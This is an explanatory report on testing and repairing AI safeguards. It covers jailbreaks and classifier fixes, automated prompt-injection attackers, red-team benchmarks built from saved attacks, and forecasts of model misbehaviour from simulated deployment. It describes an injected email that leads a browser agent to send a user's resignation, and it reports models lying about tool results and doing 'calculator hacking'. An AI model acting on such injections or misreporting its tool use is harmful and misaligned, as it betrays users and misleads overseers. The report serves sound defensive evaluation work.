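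Testing the technique on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find could settle much of this disagreement. Known and planted flaws that weaker models can find are too easy to show how far the technique goes. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it describes used the tasks in Amazon's report. If Fable 5 found the harder flaws, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other criteria would count. The technique would probably score high on discoverability, since the press described it within days, and on breadth if it worked on many types of flaw.

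The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because the same output could count as a safeguard failure under its list of cyber activities and as merely informational under its severity scale. The list puts exploit development in the high-risk group that Anthropic intends to block, while the scale gives no points for an exploit that any model can write. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of the repairs, which would make them ordinary defensive work.

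Under the draft scale, reviewers can also raise a rating when a jailbreak has no near-term fix. Moussouris argues that nobody can meaningfully fix this one because the behaviour is too useful to remove, though she would presumably object to anyone using her argument to raise the rating.

The UK institute's jailbreak is harder to dismiss. On 30 June, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, meaning they worked only on requests unlikely to do harm. Davies had described malicious answers and malicious actions by an agent. Both descriptions could be accurate if the results had little practical use, but a reader would need to see the institute's outputs, or an independent rating of them, to know.

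### Checking that a repair works

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is a score on a fixed test. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop a known technique and then measured how often it did. If 5 of 1,000 test requests got through, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be narrow, from 0.2% to 1.2%, but it would apply only to requests like those in the test. Attackers who learn that a technique no longer works will try something else, and adaptive attackers have broken published defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack.

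The share of real attacks that a repair stops depends on how many attackers switch. Suppose a fifth of them keep using the original technique, which the classifier blocks 99% of the time, and the rest move to variants, which it blocks 60% of the time:

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 60% ≈ 68%

A proper check therefore needs variants of the attack with different wording, languages and formats. The testers should keep these variants out of the classifier's training data, or the score will again reflect performance on examples the classifier has already seen.

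Testing the repair also requires new attackers, because people who have spent weeks on one technique tend to think of variations on it. The new attackers should know how the repair works but have had no part in making it. As with a bounty, the developer should report how many hours the attackers spent and how much they could earn.

Fable 5's repair did get some outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But if the old safeguards were already that strong, this doesn't show how much the repair improved them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its red team worked with Anthropic to strengthen the protections. The team is therefore a poor choice for testing them independently, and Amazon also sells access to Fable 5. Neither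 company's announcement gives the hours spent, the number of attempts or the success rate on new attacks.

Finally, testers have to count the harmless requests that the repaired system blocks. A random sample of ordinary traffic gives the overall rate, and a separate set of harmless requests that resemble the attack shows who is affected. The random sample has to be large. If the rate of wrongful blocks has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 harmless requests will contain about three blocks instead of one, with a 20% chance of no more than one. A sample of 10,000 will contain about 30 instead of 10, which makes the increase easy to detect.

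### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% sounds small, but it isn't for a large service. With 50 million harmless requests a day, the number of wrongful blocks changes as follows:

before: 50,000,000 × 0.1% = 50,000 a day

after: 50,000,000 × 0.3% = 150,000 a day

The repair blocks 100,000 more harmless requests every day. If it also stops 100 attacks a day, it blocks 1,000 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That might be a good trade if the attacks would help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be a terrible one if they would only help someone find flaws that any model can find.

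The extra blocks won't be spread evenly either. If all 100,000 fell on 2 million debugging requests, one in twenty of those would be blocked. Programmers would complain, although the average block rate across all users would hardly change.

Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't publish a rate. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing known flaws as benign uses, so these blocks are mistakes by its own standard. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra blocks partly support her warning. They do less damage than outright refusals would, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead and the user gets a notice.

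Anthropic had already accepted a much greater loss of usefulness in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the version released on 7 August sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 still wouldn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists gained little.

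The 85% figure covers all requests the classifier diverted, so it doesn't exactly measure the fall in wrongful blocks. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often. Readers can see how much convenience users gained, but not how much protection, if any, was lost. A developer that loosens or tightens a safeguard should publish figures for the effect on both convenience and protection.

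Wrongful blocks can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic partly for this reason. Anthropic meant its September release to cut cyber interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. Losing customers is mainly a commercial problem, but if they move to a model with weaker safeguards, the stricter classifier may not have made anyone safer.

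### How quickly developers can repair a safeguard

The classifier for Fable 5 took Anthropic about two weeks. Researchers have been trying to speed up such repairs since at least 2024, when *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues) tested how much a defence could learn from a single example of each attack.

Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They then trained the classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless requests.

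The success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants that the classifier hadn't seen. Including the imitations lowered the average success rate across both groups from about 12% to 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Peng and colleagues also tried the quickest kind of repair, having a model write text patterns to block. These patterns worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the variants.

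The 15-fold figure is the better guide to real use, but it may still be too optimistic. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody looked for a way around the repaired classifier. They accept that attackers who know how the repair works may find one. Their harmless requests came from real conversations after a filter had removed anything inappropriate, which probably left few of the borderline questions that cause most wrongful blocks.

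Later systems repeat the process as new attacks appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails, or safeguard classifiers, stopped as few as 12% of jailbreak attacks of kinds they hadn't been trained on. Its own guardrail stopped all of them after a median of two updates. Learning new attacks can make a classifier worse at handling familiar data. On such data, the updated guardrail scored 85% by F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, while a competing guardrail scored 80% after similar updates.

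*DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail continuously against an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks. This figure doesn't account for safe content that the guardrail wrongly blocked.

The most practical evidence comes from a commercial product, a small guardrail made by the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates it. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, all the harmless conversations are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, such as ones that discourage gambling. The guardrail therefore has to learn to recognize what the user wants instead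 of reacting to the subject alone.

The system next checks whether the current guardrail blocks too much or misses too much, since it usually does one or the other on an unfamiliar threat. It adjusts the training data to correct that error and retrains the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. Staff used to handle three or four new threats a month. In the two months from April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

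These times don't include noticing the attack and collecting the examples, which may take much longer than the repair. Several of the researchers also worked at Sangfor, and a threat counted as closed when the new version met the company's own standard. The threats included misinformation about territorial sovereignty as well as physical harm, so a company or government could use the same fast process to enforce political rules.

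OpenAI tries to shorten the delay before an attack is discovered by looking for attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects an agent that operates a web browser for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it for those that succeeded. This attacker model can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards.

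In one demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After finding a new class of attacks this way, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and had rolled it out to all Atlas users by December 2025.

OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which an outsider can't, so it may find some attacks first. It found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. People may also find attacks that the model misses. OpenAI's December account doesn't include success rates from before and after the repair. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on a fixed prompt-injection test. That is consistent with steady progress, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this cycle or how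 the browser agent would do against new human attackers.

### Whether endless patching is worthwhile

One objection is that developers will never finish this work. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds a similar view. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, says it held eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 before Amazon's became public. It tests each model against every attack that has ever worked, and concludes that defences keep improving but never stop every attack. 0DIN has a commercial interest in there being more attacks to find, but the developers don't dispute the general point.

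OpenAI answers that each repair makes attacking the model take more effort. This can be true even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find. Suppose each jailbreak takes an attacker 100 hours to develop. If it works for 16 weeks, those 100 hours give the attacker 112 days of use. If the developer closes each jailbreak after one day, the attacker has to spend 100 hours for every day of use, which is 112 times as much work per day.

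Most of that gain depends on noticing the attack quickly. If a developer takes 30 days to discover a jailbreak, cutting the repair time from seven days to one shortens the attacker's window only from 37 days to 31. Spending money on monitoring or on a better channel for outside reports might then help more than spending it on faster classifier training.

The argument about cost is much weaker when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. Someone who gets a complete set of dangerous instructions still has them after the developer fixes the jailbreak the next day. Rapid response is better suited to stopping fraud or a long hacking campaign, where the attacker has to keep using the model.

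It also fails if each repair leaves an easy variant, because an attacker who can adapt a blocked jailbreak in ten minutes is barely slowed down. Developers can check by recording how many hours skilled attackers need to find a working attack after each round of repairs. If the hours increase, the repairs are strengthening the defence overall rather than only removing individual attacks.

Wrongful blocks may accumulate over successive repairs even if the protection doesn't. Ten repairs that each raise the rate of wrongful blocks by 0.02 percentage points would block an extra 100,000 requests a day, as in the earlier example. Developers therefore need to revisit old repairs and narrow those that are broader than necessary, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

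Developers and users can also limit what a successful attack on an agent can do, as the National Cyber Security Centre recommends. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, to check its requests for confirmation and to give it narrow instructions. An agent with no access to a bank account can't send money from it, even if an injection succeeds. These precautions do little against jailbreaks, because a user who is attacking the model will approve any request for confirmation.

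## Turning collected attacks into tests for the next model

After fixing a model's vulnerability to an attack, a developer can save the attack and try it on the next model. A few thousand saved attacks make a repeatable test that costs far less than another contest. This test is a static benchmark, but every prompt in it has worked against a recent model at least once.

### Building the test set

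The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena built a test set of 2,679 attacks from the successful ones they collected. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, they used digital fingerprints of the text to remove identical attacks on the same model and scenario, then kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. The organisers of the larger 2025 contest built their 4,700-attack Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark similarly. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, they had a stricter model judge filter the successful attacks, then drew up to five for each pairing.

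The cap matters because most of the successful attacks were against weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly a fifth of the Arena's successful attacks but only 13% of the test set. Claude Opus 4.5's share rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%, which is still only 44 attacks.

Fingerprints catch only exact copies, since changing a single comma produces a new fingerprint. The Arena's largest family of attacks had 63 nearly identical members. A builder who wants each item to test something different also has to group attacks by meaning and keep only a few from each group.

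Choosing attacks because they worked once can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved, because many attacks work only some of the time. Suppose a developer collects 100 attacks that each broke its old model once, and 50 of them break the new model. If only 50 would break the old model on a second run, the new model is no improvement. The developer therefore needs to rerun the attacks on the old model too, preferably several times each. The Arena's organisers, however, found it impractical to run each attack more than once per model.

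### Which attacks work on other models

The organisers ran the test set on 15 models: the 13 from the contest, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four models that can't read images got a shorter set of 2,449 attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL. These rates were higher than in the contest because the test set leaves out failed attempts.

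How well an attack worked elsewhere depended heavily on which model it had first broken.

| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
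| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on weaker models |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way pattern, in which attacks that work on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. In the 2025 contest, too, attacks on the more robust models transferred best. One of that contest's organisers put overall transfer at 15% to 50%, depending on the model, in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

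The Arena's organisers suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work on weaker models. The pattern may also exist because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, so the attacks that finally broke Opus 4.5 may already have worked on several weaker models. The organisers acknowledge that this reuse may have inflated the transfer rates. With 44 Opus attacks, a transfer rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

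Under either explanation, someone building a test for the next strong model should look first for attacks that broke the strongest current one. But those attacks are scarce and come from only about a third of the main scenarios, so a test made from them alone would leave out most of the tasks on which an agent might fail.

The set is also slightly unfair to the contest models, because each faces attacks that the organisers included because they had already broken it. This probably doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the set and the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16%. Even if all 344 attacks taken from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, it would still have failed on 37% of the rest.

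### How the mix of attacks changes the score

Suppose a new model fails on 50% of the 44 attacks from a strong model and on 2% of the 2,635 attacks from weaker ones. These failure rates are invented, but the group sizes are the Arena's. The model fails on 22 attacks in the first group and about 53 in the second:

counting every attack equally: (22 + 53) ÷ 2,679 ≈ 2.8%

counting the two groups equally: (50% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 26%

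The model looks nearly secure at 2.8% and badly exposed at 26%. The 2.8% depends on an arbitrary mix of attacks, most of which came from weak models because they were easy to break. The 26% is a better measure of the risk from a skilled attacker, who would concentrate on the attacks most likely to work. But it is much less precise, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 33%, because half of it is based on 44 attacks.

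A tester can publish the 50% and the 2% separately instead of choosing between them. The attacks from weak models are still worth running because they help compare weaker models and can reveal that a new version has lost resistance an older one had.

### Rebuilding a benchmark by machine

Contests take weeks and depend on a small number of skilled people. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that software can rebuild when the old version becomes outdated. The system starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an older fixed benchmark. Published attack programs rewrite the requests to get past the safeguards of four small open models. The system tries the rewritten prompts on all four models and keeps the 500 that succeed against the most models. Those 500 form a fixed test for other models.

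The selected prompts succeeded 82% of the time on ten models that were not used to build the test, compared with 53% for a random 500 prompts from the same pool and 18% for HarmBench. The set with the highest success rate was worse at distinguishing models, however. It clearly separated 32 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 38 for a set built by choosing the best prompts for each request in turn. Scores bunch together when nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, just as they do when nearly every prompt fails.

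A rebuilt benchmark should rank the same models in roughly the same order as the previous version. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt theirs without any of the original 500 prompts, and 4 of the 45 pairs changed order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is then:

1 − 2 × (4 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.82

Agreement averaged 0.89 across five changes to how the benchmark was built. That is good, but the comparison is between versions of one benchmark that use the same requests and mostly the same attack programs. It isn't evidence that the rankings match those of older benchmarks, or that they would match the results of a human contest.

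Software can only rebuild the test from known kinds of attack, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace red-teaming. Choosing prompts with four small models could also be a problem for testing the strongest systems, because attacks on weak models transferred poorly in the Arena. The prompts did work on OpenAI's o1 more than 60% of the time, but only 7% of them worked on one hardened version of Llama 3.

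### Why extra rounds can stop helping

Developers who collect attacks, train on them and collect more hope that each round will make the next model better. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out when this should happen for classifiers. In its simplest model, developers train a classifier, people find its mistakes, and developers train another classifier on the original data mixed with all the mistakes found so far. At the end, the classifiers vote on each case.

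The generous assumptions are that a perfect classifier exists, data is unlimited, people find the full range of each classifier's mistakes, and the cases that matter stay the same. The one limitation is that training is imperfect, so each new classifier may be wrong on a share ε of its own training data.

Under these assumptions, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε², provided the starting data resemble the cases that matter. A simple version of the argument takes the two to be identical. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of cases. Its mistakes make up half of the next round's data, so the second classifier can repeat at most a share 2ε of them without exceeding its own error limit. The two are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third classifier shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second,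 which may itself be wrong on up to 2ε of cases. A vote of three fails only when at least two are wrong:

error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases.

After three rounds, further rounds can improve the guarantee by no more than a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow and however the developers weight the data or the votes. This is because each extra round makes it easier for the classifier to forget what it learned in an earlier one. For example, if the training data have 20 equal parts, a classifier with a total error of 1% could make all its mistakes in one part and be wrong on 20% of it.

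This is a worst case, and many sequences of rounds could do better. But in simulations of the process on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero, although zero was achievable. A more complicated design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, reduces the error to a multiple of ε³ but needs nine consecutive rounds of collection.

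Bad labels also cause trouble, because people hunting for mistakes will keep finding the mislabelled cases. Suppose 5% of cases have random yes-or-no labels and a classifier is wrong on 1% of the others. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all cases, while its real mistakes make up only 0.95%. About 72% of the apparent mistakes that go into the next round are then noise. Outputs that safety experts disagree about could harm a safeguard classifier in the same way.

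The theory is most relevant to developers who keep retraining such a classifier on new attacks, since the tenth batch may help less than the second. But it isn't a reason to stop holding contests, because real attackers invent new methods, which change the cases that matter.

### When developers train on the test

Training a model on shared attacks is a sensible way to repair it, but a good score on the same attacks afterwards may only reflect memorization.

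A large part of the Arena's test set has this problem, because each partner developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. Of the 2,679 attacks, 957 were on open-weight models and 337 were on the three Claude models, so Anthropic received 1,294, or 48% of the test. By the same count, OpenAI received 46%.

Attacks that a developer didn't receive can be used to check whether its training generalises. Suppose a new Claude model, trained on the attacks Anthropic received, fails on 0.5% of those and 4% of the others. The gap could mean that the model has memorised the first group, or only that the second group is harder. Testing the previous model, which didn't have this training, on both groups helps to distinguish these explanations. If the previous model failed on 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, the training helped only with the attacks it included.

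Near-copies can make such a check misleading. If a developer trains on a random four-fifths of that family of 63 attacks and holds back the rest, the model will have seen a near-copy of each of the 12 or 13 held-out attacks. Holding back whole families, or every attack from certain participants, gives a more accurate result.

Reflection's tests of its Beam model show how much results can differ between fixed and fresh attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the company trained Beam partly on attacks that had broken earlier versions and on data from Gray Swan. In one test, Reflection then planted the same message, without adapting it, in material that each model read. When Beam had a short instruction to ignore such messages, the attack worked in 0.3% of trials on one set of tasks and in none on another. Several rival models scored close to zero even without the instruction. Reflection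 warns that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but Shade still found a working attack in most scenarios involving prompt injection, cyberattacks and some other harms. Even these results may overstate Beam's robustness, because Shade had learned from attacks in Gray Swan's contests, and Gray Swan had supplied some of Beam's training data.

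In little more than a year, the ART benchmark went from being very hard for Claude models to being nearly useless for testing them. In 2025, most of the 19 models tested failed in almost every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers later had a 63% success rate against Opus 4.5 with 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports a success rate against Claude Mythos Preview on ART of 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero for 100. These scores alone don't show whether the models really improved or were just familiar with the attacks.

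Newer tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. TechFeed reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes replaced ART with a set of 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios. With 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 did much worse against live attackers. VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers attacked its browser agent in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with a hijack rate of 31% before safeguards engaged. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with the 5.5%, but a buyer who saw only the lower figure would have had a poor idea of the risk in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.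 If these are the same 129, they were not entirely new to Anthropic, which had already seen how its previous model failed in them.

### Secret holdouts, expiry dates and fresh rounds

Keeping attacks secret is the easiest way to stop developers from training on them. ART's organisers planned a private leaderboard for this reason, and the Arena's organisers run their full set on request. But testing a closed model means sending the attacks to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to store or train on them. A developer can also fit its model to a secret test without reading it, by submitting, say, 20 versions and releasing the one that scores best. Limiting submissions makes this harder. Even a test that stays secret becomes outdated as attackers invent methods it doesn't include.

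Organisers can deal with ageing attacks by setting an expiry date for each one in advance. After that date, the attack no longer counts towards the main score and is used only to check that new models haven't lost old defences. ART was replaced only after Claude models had nearly saturated it, when its scores had already lost most of their value. A fixed date avoids that delay but sometimes retires attacks that still work.

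Fresh rounds are the only remedy that tests a model against attacks its developer has never seen. They cost the most, and their results are hard to compare over time because the participants and scenarios change. Including an old model in each round solves much of this problem. For example, attacks on the old model might succeed 2% of the time in spring and 4% in autumn, while attacks on a new model succeed 3% of the time in autumn. The new model does better than the old one under the same autumn conditions, even though its 3% is higher than the old model's 2% in spring.

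The best way to run a test that will inform release decisions is probably to collect new attacks regularly, hold back whole families of them, and retire each set when the next is ready. The Arena's organisers intended something close to this, saying they would try to deliver quarterly updates. They have held rounds often enough, since the six listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* all took place within a year.

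Public results seem to have come more slowly. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a March 2026 post about the first results, then nothing until an August post about misleading security vendors. Gray Swan may have published later results elsewhere, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has used a newer test, the 1,130-attack set. But outsiders also need regular results, because the 13 models in the March results all date from 2025 and several already have successors.

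## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

Saved attacks can show whether a new model has a known weakness, but they can't show how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because people saved them for the trouble they caused.

A model can fail far more often on a safety test than in everyday use. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content for 16.9% of the challenging prompts in that category. In real use it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, so the test rate was about 1,200 times the real one. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so a developer can't correct every test score by dividing by the same number. The test recorded no failures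 on extremism, yet 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies contained extremist content.

Estimating everyday rates takes everyday conversations. The deployment simulation that OpenAI described in June 2026 gets them from users of the previous model.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues first draw user messages at random from recent conversations. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose someone asked the old model for a recipe and then for a wine to go with it. If they draw the second message, the new model sees the recipe request, the old model's recipe and the wine question, and answers only the wine question.

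An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list. The team adds any important ones, writes grading instructions for each kind on the list and freezes those instructions. A grader model labels the replies, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast for that kind. For example, if it flags 30 of 200,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

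After the release, the team runs the same grader on the new model's real replies and compares the measured rate with the forecast. Because both rates come from the same grader, a good match doesn't show that either is correct. A grader that misses half of all harassment would roughly halve both rates, so they would still agree.

The sample is also limited to ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying information removed. It excludes temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic, and any conversation with an attached file. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats, so the sample could contain a smaller share of deliberate attacks than ChatGPT's traffic as a whole.

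Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued. But in early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

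The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The team could compare the simulation with the challenging prompts on nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

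The simulation clearly did better on the cases with large changes, but there were few of them. Of the five that only the simulation got right, three concerned extremism. No model had failed on a challenging prompt about extremism, so those prompts couldn't indicate a change. A developer also couldn't pick out the cases with large changes before release, because that requires knowing the outcomes. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

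Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
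| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase nobody could have foreseen from GPT-5.2's rate alone. For harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, however, OpenAI would have forecast more accurately by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

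Across all 20 categories, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score depends on how improbable the observed number of failures would be under each forecast, so large errors on common behaviours count most. The simulation's success on lying about tools roughly cancelled its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

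The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The old rate is a very good forecast when little changes, but it can never warn a developer that a new model is worse. Since the developer can't know beforehand whether rates will change, it should compare the simulation's forecast with the old rate and read the replies wherever the two differ widely. For calculator hacking, the gap between 11.0 and 1.7 would have been a reason to check.

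Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across the three releases. This is limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate. GPT-5.4's real rates ran from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, and any method that can tell rare behaviours from common ones will produce a high correlation over such a range.

Two corrections, made after the team had seen the outcomes, changed the results. The first fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268, which had made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The second fixed the estimates based on challenging prompts. The simulation beat those estimates in 8 of 9 categories before the correction (p = 0.006) and in 6 of 9 after it (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat the p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, even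 though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate of calculator hacking tripled with GPT-5.4, but the simulation suggested that the model had almost stopped doing it.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, for example from a tool that worked differently. Flaws in the environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT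 runs on, and says it has since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because software is easier to correct than users' behaviour is to predict. But the team could trace the error only after the release. A developer can run a similar check in advance on the old model. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, so it was already missing a third of the cases. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion gives:

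36.5 × (56.0 ÷ 37.6) ≈ 54

This is much closer to the actual 63.4. But the same adjustment would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, so it doesn't improve forecasts in general.

There is less evidence about the audit for unlisted misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues show that it would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but this was a single retrospective test on a fairly common behaviour. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The team had set its detection threshold at about 0.003%, or 20 cases in 700,000. To get this figure, they assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, but nobody has tested that assumption on a subtle behaviour.

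### Replaying the work of agents

Agent conversations are harder to replay because agents act on things outside the conversation. If the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to show it. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems to get a real result could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had them, the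 judge did so 49.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

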